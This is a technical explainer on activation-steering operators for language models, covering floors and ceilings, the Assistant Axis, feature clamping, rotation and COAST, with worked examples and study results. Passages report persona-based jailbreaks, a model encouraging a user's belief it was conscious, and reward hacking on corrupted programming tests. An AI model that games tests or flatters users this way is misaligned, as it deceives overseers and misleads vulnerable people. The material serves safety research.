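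Another way to limit the damage is to use no more steering than necessary. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a system that steers only when a classifier detects a prompt about shutting the model down. The system then tries up to five coefficients and keeps the smallest one that changes the response enough and passes a check on the model's output probabilities. The paper contrasts this with AdaSteer, a 2025 method that sets the strength for each input from learned signals of harmfulness and refusal. In both designs, an input flagged by mistake may be steered at less than full strength.

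## Can an edit act only when an activation leaves its normal range?

Activation capping sets a limit on the component along v and edits only the activations that cross it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced it to keep chat models from slipping out of character. For a vector v of length one and a limit τ, the formula is

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where min picks the smaller of two numbers. Take v = (1, 0) and τ = 1. The component of A = (3, 4) is 2 above the limit, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and A stays at (3, 4). The component of B = (−1, 4) is 2 below the limit, so the formula subtracts −2 times v and B becomes (1, 4). Addition with a coefficient of 2 moves B to the same place, but it also pushes A to (5, 4).

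This limit is a floor. Replacing min with max turns it into a ceiling, which leaves B unchanged and lowers A to (1, 4). One-sided removal is a ceiling at 0.

| Component before | Floor at 1 | Ceiling at 1 | Addition, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Unlike the sign operator, the floor is a continuous edit. It raises a component of 0.9 by only 0.1, and the increase shrinks to zero as the component approaches the floor of 1. But it erases differences below the floor, since −1 and 0.9 both become 1.

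A floor also makes the smallest change that satisfies the limit. Suppose another edit adds a vector δ to h and brings the component up to at least τ. Then δ·v must be at least τ − h·v. Because v has length one, δ·v can't exceed the length of δ, and it equals that length only if δ points along v. So δ must be at least τ − h·v long, which is the length of the floor's push (2 for B). But the smallest change to the activation isn't necessarily the smallest change to the model's output, because the output is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

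### An axis for the Assistant persona

Developers train chat models to behave as helpful assistants, but the models can also take on other personas. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the usual Assistant persona from the others in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each (instructions that the model receives before a conversation). The model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which made 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged how fully each response played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those that met the standard. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference

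v = mean default activation − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

Each layer has its own Assistant Axis, calculated separately. PCA on the role vectors gives a similar direction without using the default responses to define it. The first principal component runs from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

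In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end when discussing coding but drifted away when users sought emotional support or pressed them about their own nature. Drift was also loosely associated with harm. When a model played a role in one turn and received a harmful request in the next, its position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing an angel was about as far from the Assistant end as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so a floor along this axis restrains harmless characters as well as dangerous ones.

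### Where the floor goes

To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured components along the axis for 912,000 responses per model, some from the default Assistant and some from other personas. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these values. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving ability.

The "normal range" depends on which responses are in that sample. Adding more responses in which the model plays characters such as ghosts and bards would lower the 25th percentile, and with it the floor. Lu and colleagues also report that the average Assistant response lies near the 25th percentile, which seems to conflict with their finding that the Assistant sits at the high end of the axis. If the average does lie there, and responses spread evenly around it, capping would push up about half of ordinary Assistant responses, though gently.

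*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a floor from two separate groups instead of a mixture. It records cosines while a model describes a concept in coherent English and while the model acts the concept out, then puts the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions. Because the floor is on the cosine, the component it requires grows with the activation's norm.

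Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Later layers can probably add the unwanted persona back to the residual stream, as they can after a projection.

A floor adds only what is needed to raise the component along v to τ, so floors at successive layers don't accumulate as additions do. If eight layers apply the same floor, and the first raises the component to τ and nothing lowers it again, the other seven add nothing.

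### The test on jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. Each consisted of an instruction to play a character likely to comply, followed by a harmful question. Without an edit, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Without a character to play, the models gave harmful answers to the same kind of question 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6 percent of 200 responses.

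Four benchmarks measured side effects:

| Benchmark | Ability | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent without a loss of measured performance. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a web page about the same research, reports a fall of roughly 50 percent. Both figures are relative to the starting rate, so a model that began at 65.3 percent would still answer harmfully about 26 percent of the time after a 60 percent fall, far more often than a model given no jailbreak.

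The researchers chose the layers and the percentile using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks whose results they report. This tends to inflate the results, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. But the fall in harm is too large for luck to explain. With 1,100 prompts, a rate of 30 percent has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while a 60 percent fall from these starting rates is at least 39 points.

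The finding that capping does not reduce ability is less certain. A score of 80 percent on 541 problems has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a setting that lowers ability by a point or two could easily appear to have no effect. Changing the software made as large a difference, since Lu and colleagues got scores 2 to 3 percent lower with vLLM, a faster program for running models, than with the Transformers library.

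One remedy is to fix the settings before the final test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of contrastive activation addition, freezes each choice of layer and coefficient, then measures behaviour and ability on new data.

Lu and colleagues tried their chosen settings on several longer conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious, and mentioned that relatives were worried. The unedited model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. These cases extend the evidence beyond jailbreaks, but the unedited model had behaved badly in all of them, so they don't show how capping affects a conversation that is going well.

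### Does a limit do less damage than a constant push?

Lu and colleagues also tried adding a constant vector along the axis during persona-based jailbreaks, and this significantly reduced harmful responses too. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism and cyberattacks.

Anthropic's page describes capping as similarly effective, and says that constant steering "risks hurting" a model's capabilities. Neither the page nor the paper's account of the addition experiment gives benchmark scores to support the claim about capabilities. The edits also acted at different layers, with addition at one middle layer and capping at 8 or 16 later ones. The study therefore doesn't show whether capping preserves more ability than equally effective constant steering.

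Two later studies compare the approaches more directly. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested addition against two edits that act only on tokens below a threshold m. Their mirror edit adds

2α(m − h·v)v

to those tokens. At α = 0.5 this is exactly a floor at m. At α = 1 it reflects the activation across the threshold, so with m = 1 it moves B's component from −1 to 3. Their other edit, the target edit, sends every token below the threshold to one fixed value on the far side, which brings back the jump that a floor avoids.

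System prompts made Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B dishonest or dismissive, and all three edits largely restored the desired behaviour. On Llama, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 at the best layers, with coherence at 87 to 89. Addition harmed general abilities most and led to more repetition in long conversations. The mirror edit preserved abilities best, while the target edit reduced them only when steering Llama towards honesty.

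Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found no such advantage. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and used the original problems to check its ability. One vector pointed towards hacking. Another pointed towards reasoning that cites a set of written rules against hacking. What Meek and colleagues call a cap is a ceiling, and what they call a floor is the edit that Lu and colleagues call a cap. All the edits acted at layer 35:

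| Edit | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hacking vector, ceiling at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking vector, ceiling at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Hacking vector, addition of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Hacking vector, addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Rules vector, addition of 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

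Ceilings and addition along the hacking vector reduced hacking about equally, and neither clearly affected the solve rate. Each percentage comes from only 60 runs, so the solve rates have a margin of error of about 9 points at 90 percent confidence, and the runs could miss a moderate difference in side effects. Along the rules vector, the floor did worse than addition.

The results may disagree because Meek and colleagues needed very little steering. Adding −2 nearly eliminated hacking, and that is a small push compared with the ceilings they tried, which ranged from 0 to −16. If a small constant push does little damage, a limit can't prevent much. But addition also did better on 309 prompts outside programming, where they trained a separate vector for each operator. The strongest ceiling left 18 percent hacks and 8 percent degenerate answers, compared with 12 and 6 percent for addition at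 a coefficient of 24. The case for limits is therefore stronger where effective steering takes a large push, but even there it needs testing.

Controlling the component doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour, whichever operator a developer uses. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis by adding a vector at layer 32. Stronger steering moved the component back towards its usual Assistant level, but the behaviour score did not recover with it. A floor on the component across eight later layers might work better, but it would still directly control only the component.

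### A floor calibrated in English

Lu and colleagues calibrated their axis and floors on English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris tested whether the calibration carries over to 30 other languages in Qwen 3 32B (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, November 2026). They averaged the model's default activations in each language, measured the component along the English axis at layers 46 to 53, and subtracted the English floor.

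Of the 31 languages, only English had an average default activation above the floor, so a cap calibrated on English would change the Assistant's ordinary activations in the other 30. The shortfall was generally larger for languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's position and its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, was 0.831. Capping would therefore act most strongly on ordinary activations in languages such as Swahili and Burmese, even if the model had not drifted.

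A new τ for each language would fix only part of this, because the axis itself changes. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt it in every language from 30 translated roles and 50 translated questions:

| Comparison with the English axis | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Second, independent English run | 0.969 |
| Spanish, the most similar | 0.911 |
| Average of 11 high-resource languages | 0.846 |
| Average of 10 medium-resource languages | 0.777 |
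| Average of 9 low-resource languages | 0.577 |
| Swahili, the least similar | 0.378 |

Sampling noise probably explains little of the gap for Swahili, since two independent Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. Translation may have introduced errors, because a language model translated the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

The choice of axis made a small difference to steering. Yoo and colleagues tested steering by addition on a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Pushing away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English axis. Pushing towards the Assistant with a small coefficient produced harmful help 1.8 points less often along the language's own axis than along the English one. With strong steering towards the Assistant, the two axes performed about equally.

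They did not generate text with capping, so its effect in these languages is unknown. An English floor might make some jailbreaks harder, since it would push activations towards the Assistant. But it would also change ordinary behaviour, and the English benchmark scores don't show whether the model would perform worse for a Swahili speaker as a result.

### Fixing a feature at a set value

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of feature vectors, using only a few of its many features at a time. Write f for the strength of one feature in an activation and d for its vector. Fixing the feature at a value c, often called clamping, changes the activation to

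h' = h + (c − f)d

and leaves everything else in it unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The edit is zero only if f already equals c. A floor is zero for every activation on the permitted side.

Suppose d = (1, 0) and the feature's strength is the component along d when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. A then has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 0. Fixing the feature at 1 gives:

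| | Before | Feature fixed at 1 | Floor at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| B | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |

Fixing removes two-thirds of A's component, even though A was already above 1. B ends up below 1 because feature strength doesn't measure how far below zero B's component was. A developer who only wants to guarantee a minimum strength can replace c − f with the larger of c − f and 0, so that the edit never lowers the feature.

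Researchers also often fix a feature at a value far outside its normal range. In the 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed value. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that it was the bridge.

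## Should an edit keep the activation's length?

Activation A = (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with v = (1, 0). Rotating A towards v until the cosine is 0.8 gives (4, 3), which still has a norm of 5. Addition reaches the same cosine with α = 2.33, but gives (5.33, 4), which has a norm of 6.67.

| | A before | After rotation | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component along v | 3 | 4 | 5.33 |
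| Everything else | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Norm | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Cosine with v | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Rotation keeps the norm fixed, so the component along v can grow only if the rest of the activation shrinks. For A, rotation shrinks the rest by a quarter, while addition leaves it unchanged and makes the activation a third longer.

### How layer normalisation treats an edit

The two edited activations point in the same direction, so layer normalisation makes them identical. RMSNorm turns both into (1.13, 0.85). If each other token's activation also has the same direction under both edits, the next attention or MLP layer receives the same input and produces the same output.

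The difference appears when the layer adds that output to the residual stream, because the stream still has the original lengths. Suppose the output is (0, 3). The rotated activation becomes (4, 6), with a cosine of 0.55, and the other becomes (5.33, 7), with a cosine of 0.61. The same output turns the shorter activation further, so later layers receive different inputs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness". The attention and MLP outputs don't depend on the stream's norm, so they change its direction less when the norm is large.

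For small edits, *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives a formula for what RMSNorm does. Write δ for a small change to h, ĥ for h scaled to length one, and S for the root mean square of h. Leaving aside the learned rescaling, the normalised copy changes by

(1/S)(δ − (δ·ĥ)ĥ)

The bracket removes the part of δ that lies along h, so lengthening an activation has no immediate effect. For A and δ = (0.1, 0), it leaves (0.064, −0.048). Addition leaves the activation's second number unchanged in the stream but lowers it in the copy that the next part uses. In that copy, addition therefore displaces some of everything else, as rotation does.

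An edit has a weaker effect in a longer stream because of the division by S. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes a related effect in video models, where one very large entry raises the root mean square, which shrinks the other entries in the copy.

Normalisation can also weaken a steering vector's effect in a language model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, each at a different layer, to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics. With a vector at layer 23 or 24, the model averaged 21 percent across six benchmarks, compared with 36 percent at layer 22 and 38 percent at layer 25. Training a vector to act just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 avoided most of this drop.

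They also tracked how an edit changes as it passes through the model. One layer later, it still shifted different tokens in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. For edits at the earliest layers, this cosine fell to about 0.3 before rising again near the end of the model. An operator can guarantee a norm or a cosine at the layer it edits, but later layers don't preserve either.

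### The case for rotation

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, made an early case for keeping an activation's norm. They found that activations in the same layer have roughly the same norm, and argued that no coefficient therefore works well for addition. A large coefficient pushes norms out of their usual range and can produce gibberish, while a small one may not change the behaviour.

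Their method trains a linear classifier to separate good activations from bad ones, with a boundary that passes through zero. It reflects each bad activation across the boundary, then uses a small neural network to predict how far to turn it. The figures show accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct answer, with standard errors of about 2.4 points:

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
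|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 36.4% | 54.3% |
| Adding a fixed vector in attention heads | 33.7% | 39.9% | not tested |
| Adding a vector predicted by a network | 33.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% |
| Their method without the angle network | 30.1% | 35.9% | 53.8% |
| Their full method | 51.8% | 52.3% | 55.0% |

The full method did far better than addition on the two Llama models. But without the angle network it gained nothing, even though a reflection also keeps the norm. Keeping the norm was therefore not enough by itself, and the improvement must depend on choosing a suitable angle for each activation.

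Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, present rotation as a general replacement for the older operators. Activation norms grow from layer to layer, so a coefficient that suits one layer may be far too small for another, whereas an angle has the same range everywhere. But the same angle doesn't have the same effect in every model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* repeats one of its tests with a rotation and uses angles ten times smaller for Gemma than for its other models. Vu and Nguyen also argue that edits should control direction, because RMSNorm discards an activation's length.

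They show that addition and projection are special cases of rotation once norms are fixed. Let θ be the angle between h and v. Its tangent is the length of the rest of the activation divided by the component along v. Addition raises the component by α, so

tan θ' = rest / (component + α)

Addition with α = 2.33 lowers A's angle from 53 degrees to 37. Projection sets the component to zero, so the resulting angle is always 90 degrees. Rescaling both results to a norm of 5 gives (4, 3) and (0, 5), which are rotations of A.

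This equivalence applies to one activation at a time. Addition with α = 2 turns A by 14 degrees and B by 28, so no single rotation angle reproduces its effect across a whole text. The equivalence also requires the rescaling step, which ordinary addition and projection don't include. Vu and Nguyen accept that RMSNorm only keeps norms fairly stable, and that the older operators are approximate rotations in practice.

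They count it as an advantage that rotation can reach any angle, while addition can only reach angles between 0 and 180 degrees. But in the plane that contains h and v, a rotation past 180 degrees reverses everything else in the activation. At 270 degrees, A becomes (0, −5). It has no honesty component, as at 90 degrees, but the number that stands for topic, grammar and language has changed sign.

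### Rotating in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen avoid this problem by using the same plane for every activation. One axis is v. To find the other, w, they calculate a mean-difference vector at every layer, run PCA on these vectors, and take the part of the first principal component that is at right angles to v. The edit moves only p, the part of the activation that lies in this plane:

h' = h − p + ‖p‖(v cos θ + w sin θ)

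Here θ is the angle at which p should end up. To compare this with rotation towards v, split A's second number, 4, into 2.4 along w and 3.2 along all the remaining directions:

| Edit | Result | Norm | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2.4, 3.2) | 5 | 0.60 |
| Rotation towards v, to a cosine of 0.8 | (4, 1.8, 2.4) | 5 | 0.80 |
| Rotation in the fixed plane, θ = 0° | (3.84, 0, 3.2) | 5 | 0.77 |

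Rotation towards v shrinks both of the other numbers by a quarter. Rotation in the fixed plane doesn't change the third number, which stands for thousands of dimensions in a real model. But it can't raise the cosine above 0.77 here, because it only rotates the part of the activation that lies in the plane.

Vu and Nguyen apply the edit after each normalisation step, to the copies that the attention and MLP parts receive, not to the residual stream itself. Nothing rescales these copies before the model uses them, so a change of length would take effect at once. Keeping the length fixed is therefore a more useful precaution there than in the residual stream.

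They compared the two kinds of plane by rotating activations around the full circle in 10-degree steps and calculating the unedited model's perplexity on the answers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Model | No edit | Fixed plane, average | Fixed plane, highest | Plane of h and v, average | Plane of h and v, highest |
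|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

The fixed plane is much more stable over the whole circle, but the circle includes edits that few developers would want. In the plane of h and v, an angle of 0 degrees turns A into (5, 0), which has only an honesty component, and angles past 180 degrees reverse the rest of the activation. Near 90 degrees, where the edit is a rescaled projection, benchmark scores in the plane of h and v were close to those of the unedited model. The comparison is therefore good evidence against large rotations in that plane, but weak evidence against small ones. Low perplexity also isn't always a good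 sign, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

Vu and Nguyen also tested a version that rotates only activations with a positive component along v. On six benchmarks of 100 questions each, this version mostly preserved accuracy across the full circle of angles, except in Qwen2.5 3B, where accuracy fell at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. When they rotated every activation, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text. Both models also answered some English prompts with refusals in other languages, which for Qwen was mainly Chinese. Vu and Nguyen suspect that several features share the rotation plane in small models.

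*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) offers a different explanation for such failures, that the formula for the fixed plane does not keep the norm, but the formula as printed does keep it. It replaces p with a vector of the same length in the same plane, and the rest of h is at right angles to that plane. As a counterexample, Dang and Ngo set θ to 0 and expect h to stay unchanged, as it would if θ were the angle through which p turns. But θ is the angle at which p ends, so setting it to 0 changes A to (3.84, 0, 3.2), a different activation with the same norm.

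Other methods rotate towards v itself. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes one of these, Spherical Steering, which turns an activation towards v without changing its norm if the activation points sufficiently towards −v.

### Separating the angle from the length

An addition changes both the angle and the norm, so an experiment that pits it against a rotation can't show which change matters. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two by comparing six operators that used the same steering vectors. In this table, the setting of each operator brings A to a cosine of 0.8, or would do so before any lengthening, and the last column shows what the same setting does to B = (−1, 4):

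| Operator | Setting | Keeps the norm | A becomes | B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | α = 2.33 | No | (5.33, 4) | (1.33, 4) |
| Addition, then rescaling | α = 2.33 | Yes | (4, 3) | (1.30, 3.91) |
| Rotation by a set angle | 16.3° | Yes | (4, 3) | (0.16, 4.12) |
| Addition to a set cosine | 0.8 | No | (5.33, 4) | (5.33, 4) |
| Rotation to a set cosine | 0.8 | Yes | (4, 3) | (3.30, 2.47) |
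| Rotation to a set cosine, then lengthening by 20% | 0.8 | No | (4.8, 3.6) | (3.96, 2.97) |

The first three apply one fixed strength to every token, so B ends with a cosine of 0.32, 0.32 or 0.04. The last three bring every token to the same cosine. Addition can do this only with a different α for each token. If h has norm n and cosine c, and q is the target cosine, then

α = n(q√(1 − c²)/√(1 − q²) − c)

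This gives 2.33 for A and 6.33 for B. The edited activation is √(1 − c²)/√(1 − q²) times as long as the original. If the cosine starts at zero, addition makes the activation 5 percent longer when the target is 0.3, 15 percent longer when it is 0.5, and 40 percent longer when it is 0.7. Addition and rotation therefore produce activations of similar length until the target is high.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They built each vector by taking the mean difference over 256 pairs of texts, and edited every token at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. The concepts were truthfulness (TruthfulQA), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). For the fixed-strength operators, they searched for the setting at which the average cosine reached the target.

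They first asked where the concept information lies, by training linear classifiers on the full activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the norms alone. These are average accuracies across the seven models:

| Dataset | Full activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
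| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Removing the norm lowered the score by at most 0.9 points in every model, and the norm alone was barely better than guessing. The small drop is unsurprising in the Llama and Qwen models. At the edited layer, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was only 6 to 9 percent of its mean, so scaling the activations to length one hardly changed their relative positions. Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its norm varied much more, with a standard deviation of 53 percent of the mean, and direction alone still did as well as the full activation.

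Gemma is also an exception to Pham and Nguyen's observation that norms within a layer are similar. Even in Llama and Qwen, the activation of a prompt's first token can have a far larger norm than the others. An operator that preserves norms should therefore preserve each token's own norm rather than impose a shared one.

Keeping the norm was harmful at high target cosines, even if the norm carries no information about the concept. Addition and rotation to the same cosine give identical directions, but rotation, which keeps the norm, led to much higher perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text and usually to lower accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

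To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a set cosine and multiplied their length by a factor from 0.9 to 1.2. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's and the change in task score in percentage points. The task score is accuracy for TruthfulQA and the share of positive or non-toxic text for the other datasets.

| Target cosine | Measure | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
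|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Perplexity | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| | Task score | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | Perplexity | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| | Task score | +6.5 | +6.0 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | Perplexity | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| | Task score | +6.7 | +6.7 | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | Perplexity | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |
| | Task score | +2.3 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +4.8 |

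The activation's length matters most at strengths that a developer should avoid anyway. At a target of 0.7, making the activation 20 percent longer lowered perplexity from 151.8 to 83.5 times the normal level. This length was the best of the four in every run, and the task score changed little. But at 83.5 times its normal perplexity, the model is still badly broken, and its task score is lower than at a target of 0.3 or 0.5. At 0.3, the edit already achieves most of the possible gain, and perplexity differs by only a few percent across the four lengths.

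At 0.5, in the middle of the range, lengthening the activation by 20 percent cut perplexity from 8.0 to 6.2 times the normal level, and from 19.2 to 11.2 times in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A developer who needs steering this strong would do better to let the activation lengthen. The best increase may be more than 20 percent, since perplexity was still falling at that setting, the longest tested.

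Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the concept. This can't be true of the next layer's input, because that layer reads a normalised copy of the activation, which is the same whatever the activation's length. Any benefit has to arise later, when the layers' outputs are added to the residual stream. Layers may compute poor outputs from an activation whose direction has been changed a lot, and adding these outputs would change the direction of a longer activation less.

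For the fixed-strength operators, however, restoring the norm made little difference, since addition and rescaled addition performed about equally well at every target. Rotation by a set angle also keeps the norm, but it produced much higher perplexity than rescaled addition at high targets. B's results show that rotation and rescaled addition differ in how much they turn each token's activation, so how the edit is distributed across tokens can matter more than the norm.

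Very long activations may explain why the norm mattered in one comparison and not in the other. Adding a vector with a fixed coefficient α barely changes their direction, whether or not they are rescaled afterward, but setting the cosine turns them as far as the activations of other tokens.

The experiments used one layer, one way of making vectors, one random seed and two splits of the data. At least one result favours rotation. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found in a safety test that a rotation at constant norm handled harmful prompts better than a matched additive update. Both left the activations of harmless prompts largely unchanged. The two findings are compatible, because the safety test measured the target behaviour, whereas lengthening mainly improved fluency.

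### Choosing among activations of the same length

In two dimensions, a norm and a cosine leave only one sensible result. In a real model they leave a vast number, because the rest of the activation can point anywhere at right angles to v. Plain rotation keeps the rest pointing the way it did before. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether this is a good choice by turning the rest slightly while holding the norm and the cosine fixed. The changes are relative to plain rotation:

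| Extra turn | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 radians (−11°) | × 1.22 | −1.4 points | −0.5 points |
| −0.1 radians | × 1.05 | −0.3 points | +0.1 points |
| +0.1 radians | × 1.06 | −0.3 points | −0.4 points |
| +0.2 radians (+11°) | × 1.23 | −1.2 points | −1.3 points |

The extra turn did the most damage when it was towards a direction along which activations vary widely. A turn of 0.2 radians towards such a direction raised perplexity by 32 to 43 percent, compared with 15 to 21 percent for a random direction, though each range comes from only two test cases.

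Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, build a method on the idea that some directions are costlier to disturb than others. Their operator, COAST, considers all activations h' that have the same norm as h and the target cosine with v, and looks for the one that minimises

damage = (h' − h)ᵀ Σ (h' − h)

Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from general text. It penalizes a change more along directions where ordinary activations have large components than along directions where their components are usually small.

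Take A = (3, 2.4, 3.2) again, and suppose that ordinary activations have an average squared component of 9 along the second axis and 1 along the third, with no correlations between axes. Every permitted result has a component of 4 along v, so that part of the damage is the same for all of them and we can leave it out:

| Edit | Result | Damage with costs 9 and 1 | Damage with equal costs of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
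| Plain rotation | (4, 1.8, 2.4) | 3.88 | 1.00 |
| COAST for costs 9 and 1 | (4, 2.25, 1.99) | 1.68 | 1.49 |

COAST mostly preserves the second number and takes more from the third, which cuts the damage by more than half.

COAST reduces to plain rotation if changes of equal size do equal damage in every direction. The damage is then proportional to the squared distance between h' and h, which equals ‖h'‖² + ‖h‖² − 2h·h'. Both norms are fixed, so the distance is smallest when the dot product is largest. The components along v and the length of the rest of h' are also fixed, so the dot product is largest when the rest of h' points the same way as the rest of h, as it does under plain rotation.

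When some changes to the activation do more damage than others, there is usually no simple formula for the best edit. COAST starts from the plain rotation and moves step by step in the direction that lowers the damage fastest, without changing the norm or the cosine. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps reaches the best possible activation. COAST made text generation 0.9 to 4 percent slower than with no edit.

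To check whether the damage measure predicts real harm, they steered Qwen2.5 14B at various strengths with addition and COAST. On each of six benchmarks, the correlation between average damage and accuracy was below −0.9. But stronger steering both raises the damage and lowers accuracy, so any measure that grows with the strength of the edit, including the plain distance from h to h', would probably correlate strongly with accuracy too. The result comes from a single model and does not show that the values in Σ are the right ones.

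A direct comparison with plain rotation is more informative. These figures are averages over steering angles from 0 to 180 degrees:

| Model | Perplexity, rotation | Perplexity, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.60 | 6.53 | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.67 | 5.56 | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.81 | 2.80 | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.15 | 2.15 | 71.88% | 72.17% |

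Accuracy differs by at most 0.33 points, while the standard error for a single run on the benchmarks' 600 total questions is nearly 2 points. By these measures, accounting for unequal costs has made almost no difference so far. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that their steps are sometimes too large to find the best activation.

COAST had a much larger advantage over addition, with up to 20 percent higher accuracy at equal steering success. Plain rotation performed almost as well as COAST, so most of that advantage must come from features the two methods share. Both keep the norm, and both use a target cosine instead of addition's fixed coefficient. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two features.

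The number of tokens edited can matter more than the choice between these operators. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested addition and COAST on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models and five tasks, including politeness, sentiment and the format of mathematical answers. With either operator, editing only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the control gained by editing every token, and preserved more of the model's general ability.

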